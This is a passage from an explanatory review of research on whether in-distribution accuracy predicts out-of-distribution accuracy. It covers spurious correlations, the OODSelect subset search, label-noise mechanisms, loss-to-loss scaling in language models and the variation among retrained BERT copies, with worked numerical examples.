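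Teney and colleagues then showed how a survey could miss the falling trends. They kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes from the same data and put all ten networks in one plot. The trends disappeared, and the points formed a vertical line like those Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

Both patterns are real, and they have different causes. In close-up plots for a second OOD dataset, the ordinary classifiers built on one network typically differ by no more than about two points in OOD accuracy, while the networks are up to about eight points apart. The differences between networks come from the seed, so they are underspecification in D'Amour and colleagues' sense. Within each network, OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, and choosing a better seed would not remove this trade-off.

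Testing more architectures may not reveal the conflict, because different architectures often learn similar features. Selecting models by ID accuracy can also hide it. Wenzel and colleagues chose four combinations of training settings for each architecture, partly for their performance, but they also trained many networks on very few images, so their plots also included models with lower ID accuracy.

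Teney and colleagues support the finding with a simple regression model, in which a single unreliable feature can produce both the rise and the fall. Suppose one feature predicts a quantity y with an average squared error of 1, both ID and OOD. A second, spurious feature equals y plus independent noise, whose variance is 1 in the training distribution and 9 after the shift. If a model puts weight w on the spurious feature and 1 − w on the reliable one, its squared error is

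(1 − w)² + w² · (variance of the spurious feature's noise).

| Weight on spurious feature | ID error | OOD error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 (best for ID data) | 0.50 | 2.50 |

A little reliance on the spurious feature helps on both distributions, because the feature still carries some information after the shift, but more reliance helps only on the original distribution. ID and OOD performance would therefore improve together across models that give the feature a weight below 0.1, while OOD performance would fall as ID performance improved across models with weights above 0.1.

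Teney and colleagues also tested five more datasets, without the diversity method, and say they found inverse correlations on four. These cases vary in strength:

- The clearest real example is the classification of research-paper abstracts into 172 subjects, with newer papers as the OOD data. ID and OOD accuracy conflicted both between training methods and between seeds and training lengths within one method.
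- Waterbirds also showed a falling pattern, but it is an artificial dataset. Its designers pasted birds onto backgrounds that match the kind of bird in most training images but in only half of the test images.
- For toxic internet comments, the conflict was marked when the whole language model was fine-tuned and minimal when only the last layer was.
- For yearbook portraits from different periods, the relation was mostly positive, with a small conflict among the most accurate models.

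Hospital readmission was the exception, with a mostly positive relation. On Waterbirds and the comments data, the vertical axis also shows worst-subgroup accuracy, which is a harsher test than average OOD accuracy.

This shows that inverse lines occur in practice, but not that they are common. Wenzel and colleagues had allowed that such conflicts might exist, but suggested that they are rare unless someone selects the test data to produce them, as Salaudeen and colleagues do with their OODSelect method. Teney and colleagues accept that the frequency is hard to estimate.

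They suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift, going from a rising line for mild shifts to a vertical spread, then an inverse line, and finally no transfer at all. They call this ordering informal, and size can't be the whole explanation, because ImageNet models still show a rising trend on drawings, a much bigger visual change than a new hospital's stain. It matters more whether the features that models rely on become misleading.

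### A curve between majority and minority

The relation can also bend while remaining tight. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied subpopulation shifts, in which the same groups appear in both distributions but in different proportions. In their main experiments, a majority group typically made up 90% of the ID data and a minority group 10%, while each made up half of the OOD data. If M and m are a model's accuracies on the majority and the minority, then

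ID accuracy = 0.9M + 0.1m

OOD accuracy = 0.5M + 0.5m.

Suppose a change in training raises M by 2 points and lowers m by 6. ID accuracy then rises by 1.2 points and OOD accuracy falls by 2. A developer who looks only at ID accuracy would count the change as an improvement.

Liang and colleagues trained 500 models on each of six datasets, varying the architecture, settings and training time. When they plotted accuracy on the minority group against accuracy on the majority group, the points formed what they call a "moon shape", roughly a parabola that bends upwards. Along parts of the curve, models with higher majority accuracy had consistently lower minority accuracy. The curve also appeared with three training methods designed to handle distribution shift.

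The bend was strongest on three datasets with a spurious correlation, such as one in which most cats are indoors and most dogs outdoors. It remained on the probit scale, so the usual change of scale can't account for it. On the other three datasets, the minority was rare but there was no spurious correlation, and the probit scale straightened the curve into a line.

To test whether the spurious correlation caused the bend, Liang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 pictures of birds, planes, horses and cars. The task was to tell things that fly from things that stay on land, and the spurious feature was whether the picture showed an animal or a vehicle. They varied only the strength of the correlation between class and spurious feature, keeping the number of training images, the size of each class and the numbers of animals and vehicles fixed. The curve bent more as the correlation got stronger.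 This is better evidence of a cause than a comparison between datasets, which differ in many other ways.

Like a tight line, a tight curve is evidence against underspecification, because models with the same majority accuracy have similar minority accuracy. But here the models are predictable partly because they all pick up the same shortcut, to varying degrees. This also makes accuracy estimates based on agreement unreliable. On the three datasets with a spurious correlation, agreement between models was higher than their accuracy because they made the same mistakes, so an estimate from unlabelled data would have been too high.

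### Tables, where the right answer can change

The right label for a photograph of a cow is "cow" in any country, but the right label for a row in a table can vary by place because the columns often leave out something that affects it. For example, two people of the same age, education and occupation may have different chances of earning more than $50,000 in California and in Puerto Rico. Researchers call this a Y|X shift because the probability of the label Y changes for the same input X. A model that more closely fits the relation between X and Y in California may then fit the Puerto Rican relation less well, and no amount of held-out Californian data can reveal this.

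*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.81 between ID and OOD accuracy across all its models and tasks. The outliers came from the four tasks whose label frequencies changed most. But the correlation pools different tasks, and nearly every model scores high on an easy task, both ID and OOD. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about how well ID accuracy predicts the OOD ranking of models on any one task.

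A high R-squared can also come from models that have learned nothing useful. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained 934 model configurations to predict whether Californian adults earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on four other states and Puerto Rico. They trained each configuration on the original table and also on text embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes from a written version of each row.

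With the embeddings, many models collapsed, meaning they gave the same answer for everyone. All models that always answer "under $50,000" have the same ID accuracy, which is the share of Californians who earn less than that, and the same OOD accuracy, which is the share in the OOD population. In one comparison between California and Puerto Rico, 62% of the configurations had collapsed on both test sets and lay on a single point. R-squared was much higher than for the models trained on the original table, but the models that had not collapsed were far from forming a line.

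This effect can be strong. Suppose 60% of the models lie on one point and the other 40% are scattered with no relation between ID and OOD accuracy. If the centre of the scattered group is four of its standard deviations away from the point on each axis, R-squared for all the models together is 0.82, entirely because of the gap between the two groups.

The collapsed models even seemed to be among the best in Puerto Rico, where most people earn less than $50,000. In Mattioli and colleagues' illustration, they are at the upper left of the plot, with low ID and high OOD accuracy. A line from there to the working models would slope downwards, but R-squared doesn't show the direction of a slope. The collapsed models scored poorly on macro F1, which gives both answers equal weight, but using it did not remove the false correlation. Plotting the points and checking how often each model gives each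 answer are better safeguards.

Mattioli and colleagues tried three test-time adaptation methods, including TENT and one designed for tabular data. None strengthened the relation, although test-time adaptation had brought scattered networks onto a line on Camelyon17.

### Molecules and reactions

In chemistry, the strength of the relation depends on how researchers construct the shift, even when the molecules and models stay the same. Fooladi, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction*, compared 14 models, from random forests to neural networks that treat a molecule as a graph of atoms, on eight datasets with ten ways of splitting molecules into training and test sets. They report that the choice of split affects both how well the models perform OOD and how closely OOD performance follows ID performance.

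*ChemTorch*, which presents a software framework for predicting the properties of chemical reactions, reports a more regular result. It compares four models on several kinds of OOD data, and the models kept the same order of accuracy throughout. Four models can come in 24 different orders, so this is unlikely to be chance. But the four models represent reactions in very different ways, and their order could stay the same even if retrained copies of any one model varied widely in accuracy.

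## Selected subsets and constructed data where higher accuracy predicts worse results

Whether OOD accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy depends on the OOD data as much as on the models. If a shortcut still works on the usual OOD test sets, models that rely on it will do well there, and the two accuracies will still rise together. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that most popular benchmarks have this flaw, and call such benchmarks misspecified.

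### When a benchmark can reveal a shortcut

Stanford HAI gives an example from chest X-rays. Researchers trained a network to detect a collapsed lung, but many patients with the condition already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. The network learned to detect the tube. Testing at a second hospital would not reveal this if that hospital also X-rays patients after treatment. The flaw appears only in untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

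So a new source of data is not enough. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), the spurious correlation must either reverse in the OOD data or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what "sufficiently" means. Suppose a network computes two scores for each X-ray, one from the lung and one from the place where a tube would be. Each score averages +1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier that uses only the lung score has an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84%, and summing the two scores raises this to Φ(2/√2), or 92%.

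At the new hospital, the tube score averages +r for sick patients and −r for healthy ones. The first classifier is still 84% accurate, while the second's accuracy is now Φ((1 + r)/√2).

| Strength of the tube cue after the shift (r) | OOD accuracy, lung only | OOD accuracy, lung and tube |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 84% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 89% |
| 0.41 | 84% | 84% |
| 0 (no information) | 84% | 76% |
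| −1 (reversed) | 84% | 50% |

The tube cue can lose more than half its strength before relying on it does any harm. On a benchmark with r = 0.7, the spurious correlation has shifted, but a model that uses the tube still scores higher than one that doesn't.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) reports a similar simulation with linear regression. A model that used every feature predicted better than one that used only the causal feature when the other features kept their relation to the outcome, and worse when that relation reversed.

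The calculation also shows why we should not expect a strong rising line on a benchmark that meets the condition. If r = 0, ID accuracy rises from 84% to 92% across models as the weight they give the tube score increases from 0 to 1, while OOD accuracy falls from 84% to 76%.

But that argument depends on the models differing mainly in how much they rely on the tube. Suppose instead that they all add the two scores with equal weight, and that a better model's lung score averages ±2 instead of ±1. With r = 0, ID accuracy rises from 92% to 98% and OOD accuracy from 76% to 92%. The line rises even though both models would do better at the new hospital if they ignored the tube (84% and 98%). A rising line is therefore a reason to suspect, but doesn't prove, that a benchmark can't test for a shortcut. A missing line doesn't show that a benchmark is a good test either, since a handful of slides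 from one hospital or a change in the shape of the noise can also scatter the points.

According to Stanford HAI, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined image datasets from two benchmark collections, DomainBed and WILDS, and found that many show accuracy-on-the-line and so count as misspecified. They also applied their framework to Civil Comments, a dataset of two million comments from news sites, and found that spurious correlations are a concern there.

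*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) similarly contrasts the subtle shifts typical of DomainBed with three datasets whose spurious signals are simple and change strongly: Waterbirds, the celebrity portraits of CelebA, and ColoredMNIST, in which the colour of a handwritten digit is linked to its label. Even on ColoredMNIST, the harm depends on the amount of training data. With 500 training images, the OOD accuracy of an ordinarily trained model was 13 points lower than that of a model given grey digits, but with 2,000 images it was 3 points lower.

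Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST are artificial datasets whose designers chose the spurious feature. They are useful for testing whether a method avoids a known shortcut, but not for estimating how often shortcuts fail in practice. Benchmarks such as FMoW-WILDS, where the shift arose naturally, are better evidence of how often that happens. If a researcher followed the advice to prefer benchmarks without the line and then counted how often the line fails, the choice of benchmarks would determine the result.

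The argument mostly limits how far a rising line can rule out underspecification. Two models may reach the same ID accuracy, one by using signs in the lung and the other by using the tube. If the tube stays informative at the second hospital, their OOD accuracies may also be equal. The plot would then seem to show that equally accurate models behave alike, even though the test did not separate the two cues.

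### Searching for examples that reverse the line

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues start from benchmarks on which the line does rise, and search the OOD data for examples on which it falls. Their method, OODSelect, has four steps:

1. Train a large and varied collection of models on the ID data.
2. Record whether each model gets each OOD example right (1) or wrong (0).
3. Fix a number S, and look for the S examples on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with ID accuracy across models, with both accuracies on the probit scale.
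4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

Formally, step 3 gives each example j a number s_j, which is 1 if the example is in the subset and 0 if not, and solves

minimise corr(ID accuracy, accuracy on the subset), subject to Σ s_j = S.

Nobody could try every subset. There are more than 10²⁹ ways to choose just ten of the 3,929 sketches in PACS. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore let each s_j take any value between 0 and 1, and minimise

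corr(ID accuracy, weighted accuracy) + λ · (S − Σ s_j)².

The second term keeps the total weight close to S. Because the correlation changes smoothly with the weights, an ordinary gradient method can optimize them. This method may miss the best subset, so larger subsets, or ones with a more negative correlation, could exist.

They used 60% of the models to find the subset, 20% to choose the search settings and the last 20% for the reported results. For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset that they count as having an inverse line, which requires a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. A few extreme models can't dominate the rank correlation.

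| OOD data | Models | Correlation, all OOD examples | Largest falling subset | Correlation on the subset | Rank correlation on the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 1,800 | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Civil Comments | 710 | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
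| VLCS, everyday photographs | 4,200 | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Terra Incognita, new camera site | 2,980 | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 2,804 | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The X-ray models were trained on four datasets to tell whether an image shows any abnormality, and the OOD images come from a fifth. In a plot of the models, the correlation was +0.86 on the full OOD set and −0.60 on the 55,000 selected images. The −0.46 figure comes from the paper's table of results by subset size. Smaller subsets gave more extreme correlations, such as −0.99 on 10,000 X-rays and −0.77 on 1,000 wildlife photographs from Terra Incognita. In PACS, only about 6% of the sketches met the criterion.

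Rank correlations support some of these results more than others. They agree with the ordinary correlations for the X-rays and Civil Comments. They are positive for the Camelyon17 subset from hospital 5 and for the PACS sketches, so higher accuracy does not go with worse results for most of the models there, and a minority with unusual scores probably produces the negative ordinary correlation. The rank correlation is only −0.22 for the 1,000 photographs from Terra Incognita. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write that their conclusions hold with either measure, which is fair for the X-rays but too strong for PACS.

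Civil Comments also shows how much conclusions about a benchmark depend on the exact OOD set. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues regard spurious correlations as a concern in this dataset, yet on one OOD portion the correlation across 710 models is 0.98, about as strong as any in the table.

### Could the selection produce the result by itself?

Selecting examples because their results correlate negatively with ID accuracy will produce a subset on which accuracy also correlates negatively with ID accuracy, even if the individual correlations are due to chance. Suppose that models' results on each of 10,000 images are unrelated to ID accuracy and to their results on the other images. Across 1,080 models, about half of the images will still correlate negatively with ID accuracy by chance, typically at only −0.02 or −0.03. But these small correlations add up over 5,000 images, so accuracy on the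 selected half would have a correlation of about −0.86 with ID accuracy.

That correlation would vanish on new models. The separate test models rule out this version of the objection, because a correlation of −0.99 on models outside the search can't come from luck with the models inside it. The test models could still resemble the ones in the search, since a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152 make similar mistakes. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore also selected examples using some architecture families and tested on others. The strength of the correlation changed, but it stayed negative on the X-rays.

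They also compared OODSelect with simpler ways of choosing a subset. Random subsets of a reasonable size kept the strong positive correlation of the full set, so having fewer examples doesn't by itself explain the negative correlations in OODSelect's subsets. Subsets of the images least similar to the ID data, as measured by CLIP features, often showed positive correlations too.

The comparison with the most-misclassified examples is less convincing as evidence that OODSelect does not just collect hard images. Small sets of hard images had a correlation of about zero, but many of these values are exactly 0.00, as you would expect if every model got every image wrong and accuracy did not vary. Larger sets of hard X-rays, on which the models' accuracy does vary, had correlations as low as −0.44. OODSelect found −0.98 at the same size, so difficulty explains at most part of the effect.

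Wrong labels in the OOD data are another possible cause. A better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label on an X-ray, and this would also be true of new models. Wrong labels should also hurt the better models among vision-language models that had no training on the task. But those with higher ID accuracy were also more accurate on the selected examples, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 0.94 on the X-rays and 1.00 on Camelyon17, which counts against this explanation. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because the ID and OOD data may both be new to such models, or both familiar.

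A large subset can show an inverse line even when better models do worse on only a small part of it. Suppose that better models have lower raw accuracy (not probit-scaled) on a set of 10,000 X-rays, and add 40,000 X-rays that every model gets right. The added images affect every model's average in the same way, so the correlation doesn't change. The subset now has 50,000 images and still shows an inverse line, although better models are at a disadvantage on only a fifth of them.

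A correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy differs between models. The 55,000 selected X-rays are 77% of the OOD set, so the overall line rises only if the line for the other 23% rises more than three times as steeply as the line for the selected images falls. If the best model is 1 point worse than the weakest on the selected images and 10 points better on the rest, it is 1.5 points better overall, and most developers would still choose it.

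Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, makes a bolder claim in the MIT EECS article *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The percentages match the sizes of the subsets, but with a correlation of −0.3 or −0.46 across many models, the best ID model could still rank well above the bottom. The 6% comes from PACS, where the order of the models is actually reversed.

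### New models, but the same images

OODSelect's final test uses new models but not new images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues do not report testing whether a subset found on some patients predicts which other patients will have the same problem.

The selected images affect new models in the same way, so their effect is a lasting property of the images. A fresh sample from the same hospital would presumably contain a similar share of them. It is not yet known whether anyone could recognise such images in advance, which a hospital would have to do before it could protect the patients concerned.

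The evidence is mixed on whether the selected images have something in common. Subsets of different sizes overlap more than random ones would, so the search repeatedly selects some of the same images. In Terra Incognita, the selected bobcats tend to be partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the others tend to be in the centre of the picture in daylight. The selected X-rays differ from the full set in sex, race and medical devices, and 68% of them have a label for "other" pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% of the full set. These differences are real but far too small to identify the subset. The researchers also asked language models to describe what the selected photographs had in common, and got inconsistent answers.

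Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest area. This is the most useful lead in the paper, because another team could identify the same groups from medical records and test the claim on patients from another hospital.

The paper's controls do not include the same search on held-out ID images, which would help explain the inverse lines. Even without a shift, better models get some images wrong that weaker models get right, as Mania and Sra measured on ImageNet. If OODSelect found equally large subsets of the ID data on which accuracy falls as models improve, the inverse lines would reflect ordinary differences between models, not spurious correlations that break at a new hospital.

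Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write in one version of their abstract that the rising line is "often" an artifact of aggregation, but in the version NeurIPS published they write that it "can be" one. The results support the second wording. They show that a rising average can occur alongside a falling trend on a large part of the data, and the evidence for this is strong for X-rays and online comments.

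### Wrong labels and irrelevant features

OODSelect finds subsets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy, but it doesn't explain how this pattern arises. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues describe a mechanism that starts with wrong labels in the training data.

Suppose that a few signal features determine the correct label and that the data also contain many irrelevant nuisance features. If some training examples are mislabelled, a model can fit every example only by using nuisance features to memorise the mislabelled ones, so it gives those features weight. These weights do limited harm on new ID data. But if a shift moves many nuisance features in an unfavourable direction, their small effects add up and can outweigh the signal.

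Their theorem applies to a linear classifier that uses k nuisance features, under a shift that changes only those features. It has three conditions:

- Every nuisance weight that isn't zero has a size between τ and M, so the model is at least slightly sensitive to each nuisance feature it uses.
- The average shift pushes against the weights. The number γ measures how strongly, as the average push per unit of nuisance weight.
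- The model's margins are small. The margin is the weighted sum that decides the answer, and for inputs that the model assigns to the positive class it may not exceed τγk.

If C is the largest such margin and σ describes the random variation of the shift, then each of these inputs changes sides with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = k · (τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

The guaranteed probability of a changed answer depends heavily on the number of nuisance features. With τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, it is 22% for 50 nuisance features and 99% for 100. A further result relaxes the third condition, so the bound applies to whatever share of inputs has small margins.

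The second condition is harder to meet because it requires a shift that points against the model's own weights, much like the aimed shifts in the theory of underspecification. Sanyal and colleagues' simulation suggests that the inverse line needs more than the slight misalignment they argue is enough for their result. With 300 features, one of which carried the signal, the relation was negative when the shift was within 45 degrees of the worst direction and became more positive as the angle approached 90 degrees. A random direction in 300 dimensions is usually within about 7 degrees of a right angle to the worst direction, so the mechanism works only if there is some reason for the shift and the memorised features to be related.

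A spurious correlation can provide that reason, and both of the paper's image experiments include one. In the first, Sanyal and colleagues trained a small network on a version of ColoredMNIST to tell digits below five from the rest. They trained it until it fitted every training label, then tested it on correctly labelled digits with a weaker link between colour and label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were wrong.

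The second experiment used FMoW satellite images, with an added correlation between world region and the type of building or land use. The team fine-tuned more than 400 networks and tested them on the original WILDS test data.

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Every label fitted | Positive |
| Random errors, with probability 0.5 | Every label fitted | Negative |
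| Random errors, with probability 0.5 | Not every label fitted | Positive, but weaker than with correct labels |

All three groups had the same spurious correlation, so the correlation alone did not reverse the line. The reversal also required memorised errors. An error rate of 50% is far above what most developers would tolerate, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can operate in real networks but does not show that it is common. In the last row, stopping training early, regularising more strongly or using a narrower network was enough to keep the relation positive, which is encouraging in practice.

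When some labels in the linear simulation were wrong, a larger training set raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because it contained more errors and the model used more nuisance features to memorise them. In Miller and colleagues' surveys, by contrast, adding ID data raised both accuracies along a linear trend. Held-out ID accuracy improves in both cases, so someone who checked only that score would miss the drop in OOD accuracy in the simulation.

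### An inverse line is not a vertical spread

A falling line means that ID accuracy conflicts with the shifted task, which D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. Such a line contradicts accuracy-on-the-line, but is not in itself evidence for underspecification. On the 10,000 selected X-rays with a correlation of −0.99, ID accuracy accounts for about 98% of the variation in OOD accuracy between models, so models with equal ID accuracy differ little in OOD accuracy compared with the whole range of models.

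When models lie close to a line on which higher in-distribution accuracy predicts lower out-of-distribution accuracy, retraining would not help. A developer who trained ten more copies and kept the one with the best held-out score would end up with slightly lower out-of-distribution accuracy.

As OODSelect adds more X-rays to the subset, the correlation rises from −0.99 at 10,000 images to −0.02 at 60,000 and +0.85 for the full set. Around 60,000 images, ID accuracy is useless for ranking the models. This could be underspecification in its strong form, or the models could all have about the same accuracy on the subset, in which case it hardly matters which one the developer picks.

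One could look for underspecification with the same tools by choosing examples on which models with equal ID accuracy differ as much as possible, instead of examples that minimise the correlation across all models. One would then check whether further models from the same pipeline also differ on those examples.

An average could easily obscure such differences. Suppose two X-ray models have the same ID accuracy and the same accuracy on the full OOD set. If one is 3 points more accurate on the 55,000 selected images, it must be about 10 points less accurate on the remaining 16,433.

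## Language models: lines across models and differences between runs

Comparisons across many different language models give lines and smooth curves much like those for images. But when researchers retrain the same model many times, copies with nearly equal scores on ordinary tests can differ widely on tests that target a particular grammatical rule or stereotype.

### Lines in question answering

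The early evidence comes from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which consists of questions about Wikipedia passages. Each answer is a phrase in the passage. A model's F1 score measures how well the words in its answers match those in the correct answers. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets using the original procedure and tested more than 100 SQuAD models on them. For the set built from new Wikipedia passages, a linear fit between the models' original and new F1 scores had an R-squared of 0.99. The table shows the remaining three sets, which used other kinds of text. The human scores come from members of the research team.

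| Source of passages | Models' average drop in F1 (points) | Human drop in F1 (points) | Slope of the line | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

People lost at most 3 points, so harder questions probably explain only a small part of the models' losses. The lines for Reddit and Amazon also fit less closely than most of those for images. If scores on the Amazon questions have a standard deviation of 10 points, an R-squared of 0.89 means that models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

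*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to more than 350 models, with SQuAD as the ID dataset and 15 others as OOD data. Models fine-tuned on all of SQuAD followed one trend whatever their architecture or size, and two training methods designed to improve robustness did not move models above it. Models that answered zero-shot, or from a few examples in the prompt, were well above the trend. The best fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best model given examples in the prompt, but the two were about equal on the other datasets.

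As with CLIP, fine-tuning gradually removed the advantage. The effective robustness of GPT models fell as the number of SQuAD examples used to fine-tune them rose from 16 to 1,024. The main plot averages OOD scores over all 15 datasets, which range from film plots to medical articles, so a model could gain on one dataset, lose on another and stay on the trend.

### Loss on one text and loss on another

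Most language models first learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that a model's loss on its training distribution predicts its loss on other text. The relation is a curve called a shifted power law:

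loss on other text ≈ K · (loss on training distribution − E)^κ + E′.

E is the lowest loss that any model could reach on the training distribution, and it is above zero because text is never fully predictable. E′ is the loss that a model that reached E would have on the other text. K and κ are fitted to the data.

The exponent κ determines the shape of the curve. Suppose that K = 1, E = 2 and E′ = 1.5. If κ = 2, lowering the training loss from 3 to 2.5 lowers the other loss by 0.75, but lowering it from 2.5 to 2 lowers the other loss by only 0.25. If κ = 0.5, the same two steps lower the other loss by 0.29 and 0.71. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found diminishing returns, with κ above 1, when models trained on ordinary text were tested on computer code. On multiple-choice tasks, where they measured the loss on the correct answer, returns were usually increasing.

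One study used 528 language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 trained on each of six datasets. Curves fitted to their losses predicted the losses of six larger models trained with 20 times as much computation as any model used in the fit, although predictions for some multiple-choice tasks were noisy. A tight curve counts against the strong claim of underspecification as much as a straight line does. But the 88 models trained on each dataset differed in size and amount of training text, so these fits, like the image surveys, mostly compare unequal models.

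Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, changing one factor at a time to find out what shifts the curve. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve a lot. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture had little effect, and model size, context length and the optimiser settings they tested hardly mattered. This matches the image results, where models moved off the line mainly because they were trained on a different kind of data.

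Mayilvahanan and colleagues infer that two models with similar loss on the same training data will have closely matched downstream performance. This comes close to denying even the weak claim of underspecification, at least for the tasks they tested. We can check the inference against their own paired comparisons. Each row below compares two models of about 420 million parameters. Mamba and Llama are very different architectures. The last three columns give losses on the correct answers.

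| Training data | Loss on held-out training data (Mamba, Llama) | ARC-Easy, school science (Mamba, Llama) | MMLU, exam questions (Mamba, Llama) | Average of five tasks (Mamba, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90, 2.90 | 5.27, 5.73 | 2.14, 2.24 | 3.88, 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 2.75, 2.75 | 6.07, 5.96 | 4.51, 4.46 | 4.70, 4.68 |
| C4 | 3.17, 3.17 | 6.34, 6.25 | 5.04, 5.33 | 4.75, 4.78 |

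The training data matter most. On MMLU, the models trained on FineWeb-Edu have less than half the loss of those trained on C4. But models whose losses on their training data match to two decimal places can still differ by 0.46 on ARC-Easy, and most of that difference disappears in the average over five tasks. With only one model per cell, it's impossible to tell whether the architecture or the seed caused the difference.

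### From loss to accuracy and rankings

Users care more about right answers than about loss, and a lower loss doesn't always mean more right answers. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, Mamba's loss followed the power law even though its accuracy never rose above chance. Loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, while accuracy also depends on whether a wrong answer has a higher probability.

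Recent studies disagree about how well loss predicts downstream scores. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), a single curve relates validation loss to average accuracy on five tasks, across models of different sizes trained with different ways of stretching limited data. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports a nearly linear relation between loss on benchmarks and performance on them. But *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) treats a linear relation as a best case that does not always occur. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that models with similar validation loss can perform very differently, and weights some tokens more than others to restore the correlation between loss and performance. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also replaces the average loss, using the losses on individual tokens instead.

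Part of the disagreement may come from which models are ranked. As with image models, a ranking can carry over well when the models differ greatly in size but poorly when their scores are close. If models scatter around a curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, two models whose predicted scores differ by 1 point will finish in the opposite order about 24% of the time.

Rankings of training methods can also depend on the seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether training a model on artificial symbol sequences before ordinary text helps. Over three seeds, the method raised the average downstream score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Its effect on BLiMP, a test of grammar, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a researcher who used only one seed could have concluded either that the method helps grammar or that it harms it.

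Under distribution shift, loss and accuracy can rank models in opposite orders. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) trained a small Transformer to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The training strings had up to 16 bits and the OOD strings had 128. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and measured its accuracy and perplexity (the exponential of the loss).

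In-distribution, checkpoints with lower log-perplexity were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94. Out of distribution, the correlation was positive, and the checkpoint with the best accuracy had among the worst perplexity. The reason is that loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. If a model is right on a share a of the questions and always gives its chosen answer the probability c, its loss is

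−a · ln c − (1 − a) · ln(1 − c).

A model with 60% accuracy and 60% confidence has a loss of 0.67. One with 70% accuracy and 99% confidence has a loss of 1.39, so choosing by loss would pick the less accurate model. The experiment follows one small network on an artificial task. It shows that a linear relationship in loss does not guarantee one in accuracy, but not how often large models behave this way.

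### A hundred copies of BERT

The best-known retraining study of a language model predates the underspecification paper. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of Google's language model BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

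The copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples from MNLI, the dataset they were trained on. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a stress test for shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. A model using this shortcut would wrongly conclude that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on swaps like this one ranged from 0% to 66% across the copies.

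This vertical spread is large, but the copies performed fairly consistently on five of the six main categories of HANS. Even the best copy had not really mastered the swaps, since guessing would give 50%. Retraining alone produced models that ranged from terrible to mediocre on the swaps, so a developer who wanted a good one would have had to change something else.

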